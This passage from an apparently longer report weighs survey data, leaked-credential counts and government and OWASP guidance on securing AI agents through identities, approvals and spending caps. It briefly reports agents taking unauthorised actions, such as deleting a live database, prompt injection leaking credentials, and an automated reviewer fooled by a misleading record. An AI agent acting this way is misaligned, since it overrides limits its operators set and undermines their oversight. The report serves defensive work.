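A company's chance of having an incident rises with the number of agents it runs, so a high share of organisations can have incidents even if a typical agent rarely causes one. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 10 agents would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 100 agents would have a 63% chance. The Token Security survey's 65% could therefore reflect frequent incidents from a few agents or rare incidents from many. Telling these apart would require data on how many agents each company runs and how many incidents each agent caused.

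Respondents may also have missed incidents, as two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into did. But people whose companies have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey, which would make the figures too high. The surveys are good evidence that many organisations believe they have had such incidents, but not of how often agents cause them.

A common definition of agents would make future surveys easier to compare. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation offer one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is for developers who train and test highly capable agents. The center now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, and the document calls agents "super intelligence agents", but it defines them much as NIST defined AI agents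 earlier that year.

It defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker, and that compromises limits the operator has set. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the action need not affect anyone outside the organisation. Under this definition, the Replit agent's deletion of a live database was a control incident, but an agent that leaks a password because of prompt injection has not caused one. Many of SailPoint's 23% would therefore not count. Some of EMA's near misses might be full incidents, because an agent can break a limit without doing material harm.

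### Counts of exposed secrets

Counts of leaked credentials rely on files rather than on people's memories. The largest comes from GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub and sells software for finding such leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also reports that the number of public commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose by 43%. Secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6%, and the total rose because people published more code.

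Most of these secrets have no known connection with agents. According to SecurityBrief US, GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services, 81% more than the year before but only about 4% of the total. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, whose documentation often recommends putting credentials in those files. These counts don't show how many of the credentials thieves used, or how many belonged to agents rather than ordinary programs.

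About 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Coding agents may cause some of this difference, for example by publishing the files in which Claude Code saves approved commands. But people may also use Claude Code more often for new projects that connect to many services, where a leak would be more likely anyway. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

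GitGuardian's evidence on revocation is stronger, because the company tested whether the same credentials still worked. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, it found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. The figures cover credentials of all kinds, but an agent's key that nobody revokes would stay useful to a thief for just as long.

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain a leaked secret. Fewer people can see a secret in an internal repository, but an agent that searches the company's code may be able to read it.

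### The guidance and the evidence behind it

Three bodies of guidance cover agents in some detail. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, lists the ten most serious risks for applications that use agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand). They released it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). NIST has published several documents, many of them drafts or requests for comment.

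All of this is expert judgement, with little direct evidence that the recommended controls work on agents. According to Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped*, OWASP refers to recent attacks, including the impersonation of an MCP server and prompt injections that require no click from the user. These attacks show that the risks are real, but not how much a particular control reduces them.

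The Five Eyes agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, such as one in which an intruder inherits a procurement agent's privileges. They acknowledge that weaknesses in current tests can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, so they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice after a real incident in which an agent's behaviour matched risks in the guidance.

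NIST's work is less complete. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions for the public and a plan for a demonstration project. The project would cover agents inside companies, where the owner can control both the agent and the systems it uses, but not agents from untrusted sources. NIST's security controls for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals in August. A draft classification of attacks on agents (NIST, 2026) is open for comment until 18 December.

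### Identities and credentials

The guidance is most consistent on agent identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They advise companies to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it. They also recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that agents be unable to change their own privileges.

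A register would help companies find the unknown agents reported in the surveys, but not agents that use an employee's login. The agencies' advice therefore depends on companies giving agents their own credentials and keeping people's credentials away from them.

In a blog post, NIST also calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system operating it. The post is part of a series that continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) completed separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and Booth and colleagues plan to apply the guidelines to agents.

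OWASP lists identity and privilege abuse as its third risk. Vendor Akto's summary, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, recommends short-lived credentials limited to a particular repository or resource. This is similar to the Five Eyes advice and fits the evidence from the Drift and Cline incidents.

None of this settles how to choose the right permissions. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Finding *T_q*, the minimal set of actions for a task, poses the same difficulty.

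### Approvals

The Five Eyes agencies give the clearest rules on approval. They say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should approve actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews them.

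These rules fit the argument for reserving human attention for irreversible actions, but one of their examples, sending data out of the network, could work against it. An agent that uses outside services may do this hundreds of times a day. If a person had to approve every transfer, they could face a long series of prompts, which made testers in Anthropic's experiment less likely to notice a dangerous one. The agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which should reduce the number of prompts, but they don't address how many requests one person can review well.

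The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This adds less protection if all the agents read the same misleading record. The automatic reviewer that He and colleagues tested allowed a dangerous action because the record appeared to contain the user's permission, and a second reviewer reading the same record might well have allowed it too.

Vendors' advice on OWASP's risks emphasises checking actions more than involving a person. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* recommends authorisation for every action, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends it for every high-impact tool action, but in both cases the check could be automatic.

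NIST is still asking how to connect an agent's identity with that of the person who approves its actions. The technical controls that NIST, NSA and CISA list for training and testing rely on restricted network access, machines that developers use once and then discard, and ways to stop an agent quickly. They don't include an approval gate. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's configuration. This assumption is sensible after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it limits what approval can do, because people can't approve actions that use a route nobody knew about.

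### Spending limits

The guidance is weakest on spending. The Five Eyes agencies recommend limiting an agent's use of resources, for example with rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, but they don't call for a spending cap.

A rate limit controls how fast an agent works but doesn't cap its total spending. An agent limited to 10 model calls a minute could make 14,400 calls in a day. That is enough for 72 of the 200-turn jobs that cost $122.40 each without caching, for a total of about $8,800. A daily cap of $200 would stop the same agent during its second job.

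Booth and colleagues ask about identification, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection, but not about spending. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a possible control incident, but the technical controls they list don't include a budget. According to Astrix, OWASP's list includes cascading failures, which could include a loop that spreads among agents. OpenAI's guide for heads of security names runaway execution more directly.

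Timing may be part of the reason, since Khan's catalogue of overruns appeared in June 2026 and the audit by Hou and colleagues in July, both after the Five Eyes guidance. Security agencies may also regard a large bill as a problem for the finance department. But companies need someone to be responsible for the spending cap, and they may not assign anyone if the advice covers only identities and approvals.

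### Whether companies follow the advice

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys and SailPoint's came before the Five Eyes guidance, so they can show whether companies already did what it recommends, but not whether companies responded to it.

The surveys also found gaps in how organizations manage agent identities. In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and half of those respondents had done so more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, which may otherwise keep their credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the Zenity survey, only 15% said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Okta, another company that sells identity software, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* that 16% of employees share login details and passwords with AI tools.

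The figure for unknown agents depends on companies having looked for them. A company that never searched would report none and might be in a worse position. Still, 68% of the same respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of the sample were confident and had also found unknown agents. Some may have become confident because they had found them.

Human approval is more commonly reported. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions, and another 24% involved a person in most tasks. Only 13% ran agents fully autonomously. These approval practices are close to what the Five Eyes agencies recommend, though the survey doesn't show whether reviewers read the requests or whether an agent could bypass review.

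Enforcement looks weaker when an agent exceeds its scope. In that case, 38% of the organisations require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. Even if required approval always holds the action until someone grants it, only about half of them stop it before it takes effect. Yet 66% reported clear guardrails for their agents, so some of these guardrails may be written rules that nothing enforces.

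The Token Security survey's release reports financial losses but not how many companies had spend caps. Relying on people to notice a problem would be slow at many companies. In the Zenity survey, 58% said that detecting and responding to an incident took five hours or longer. At the rate in the earlier stolen-key example, five hours without a cap would cost about $1,275.
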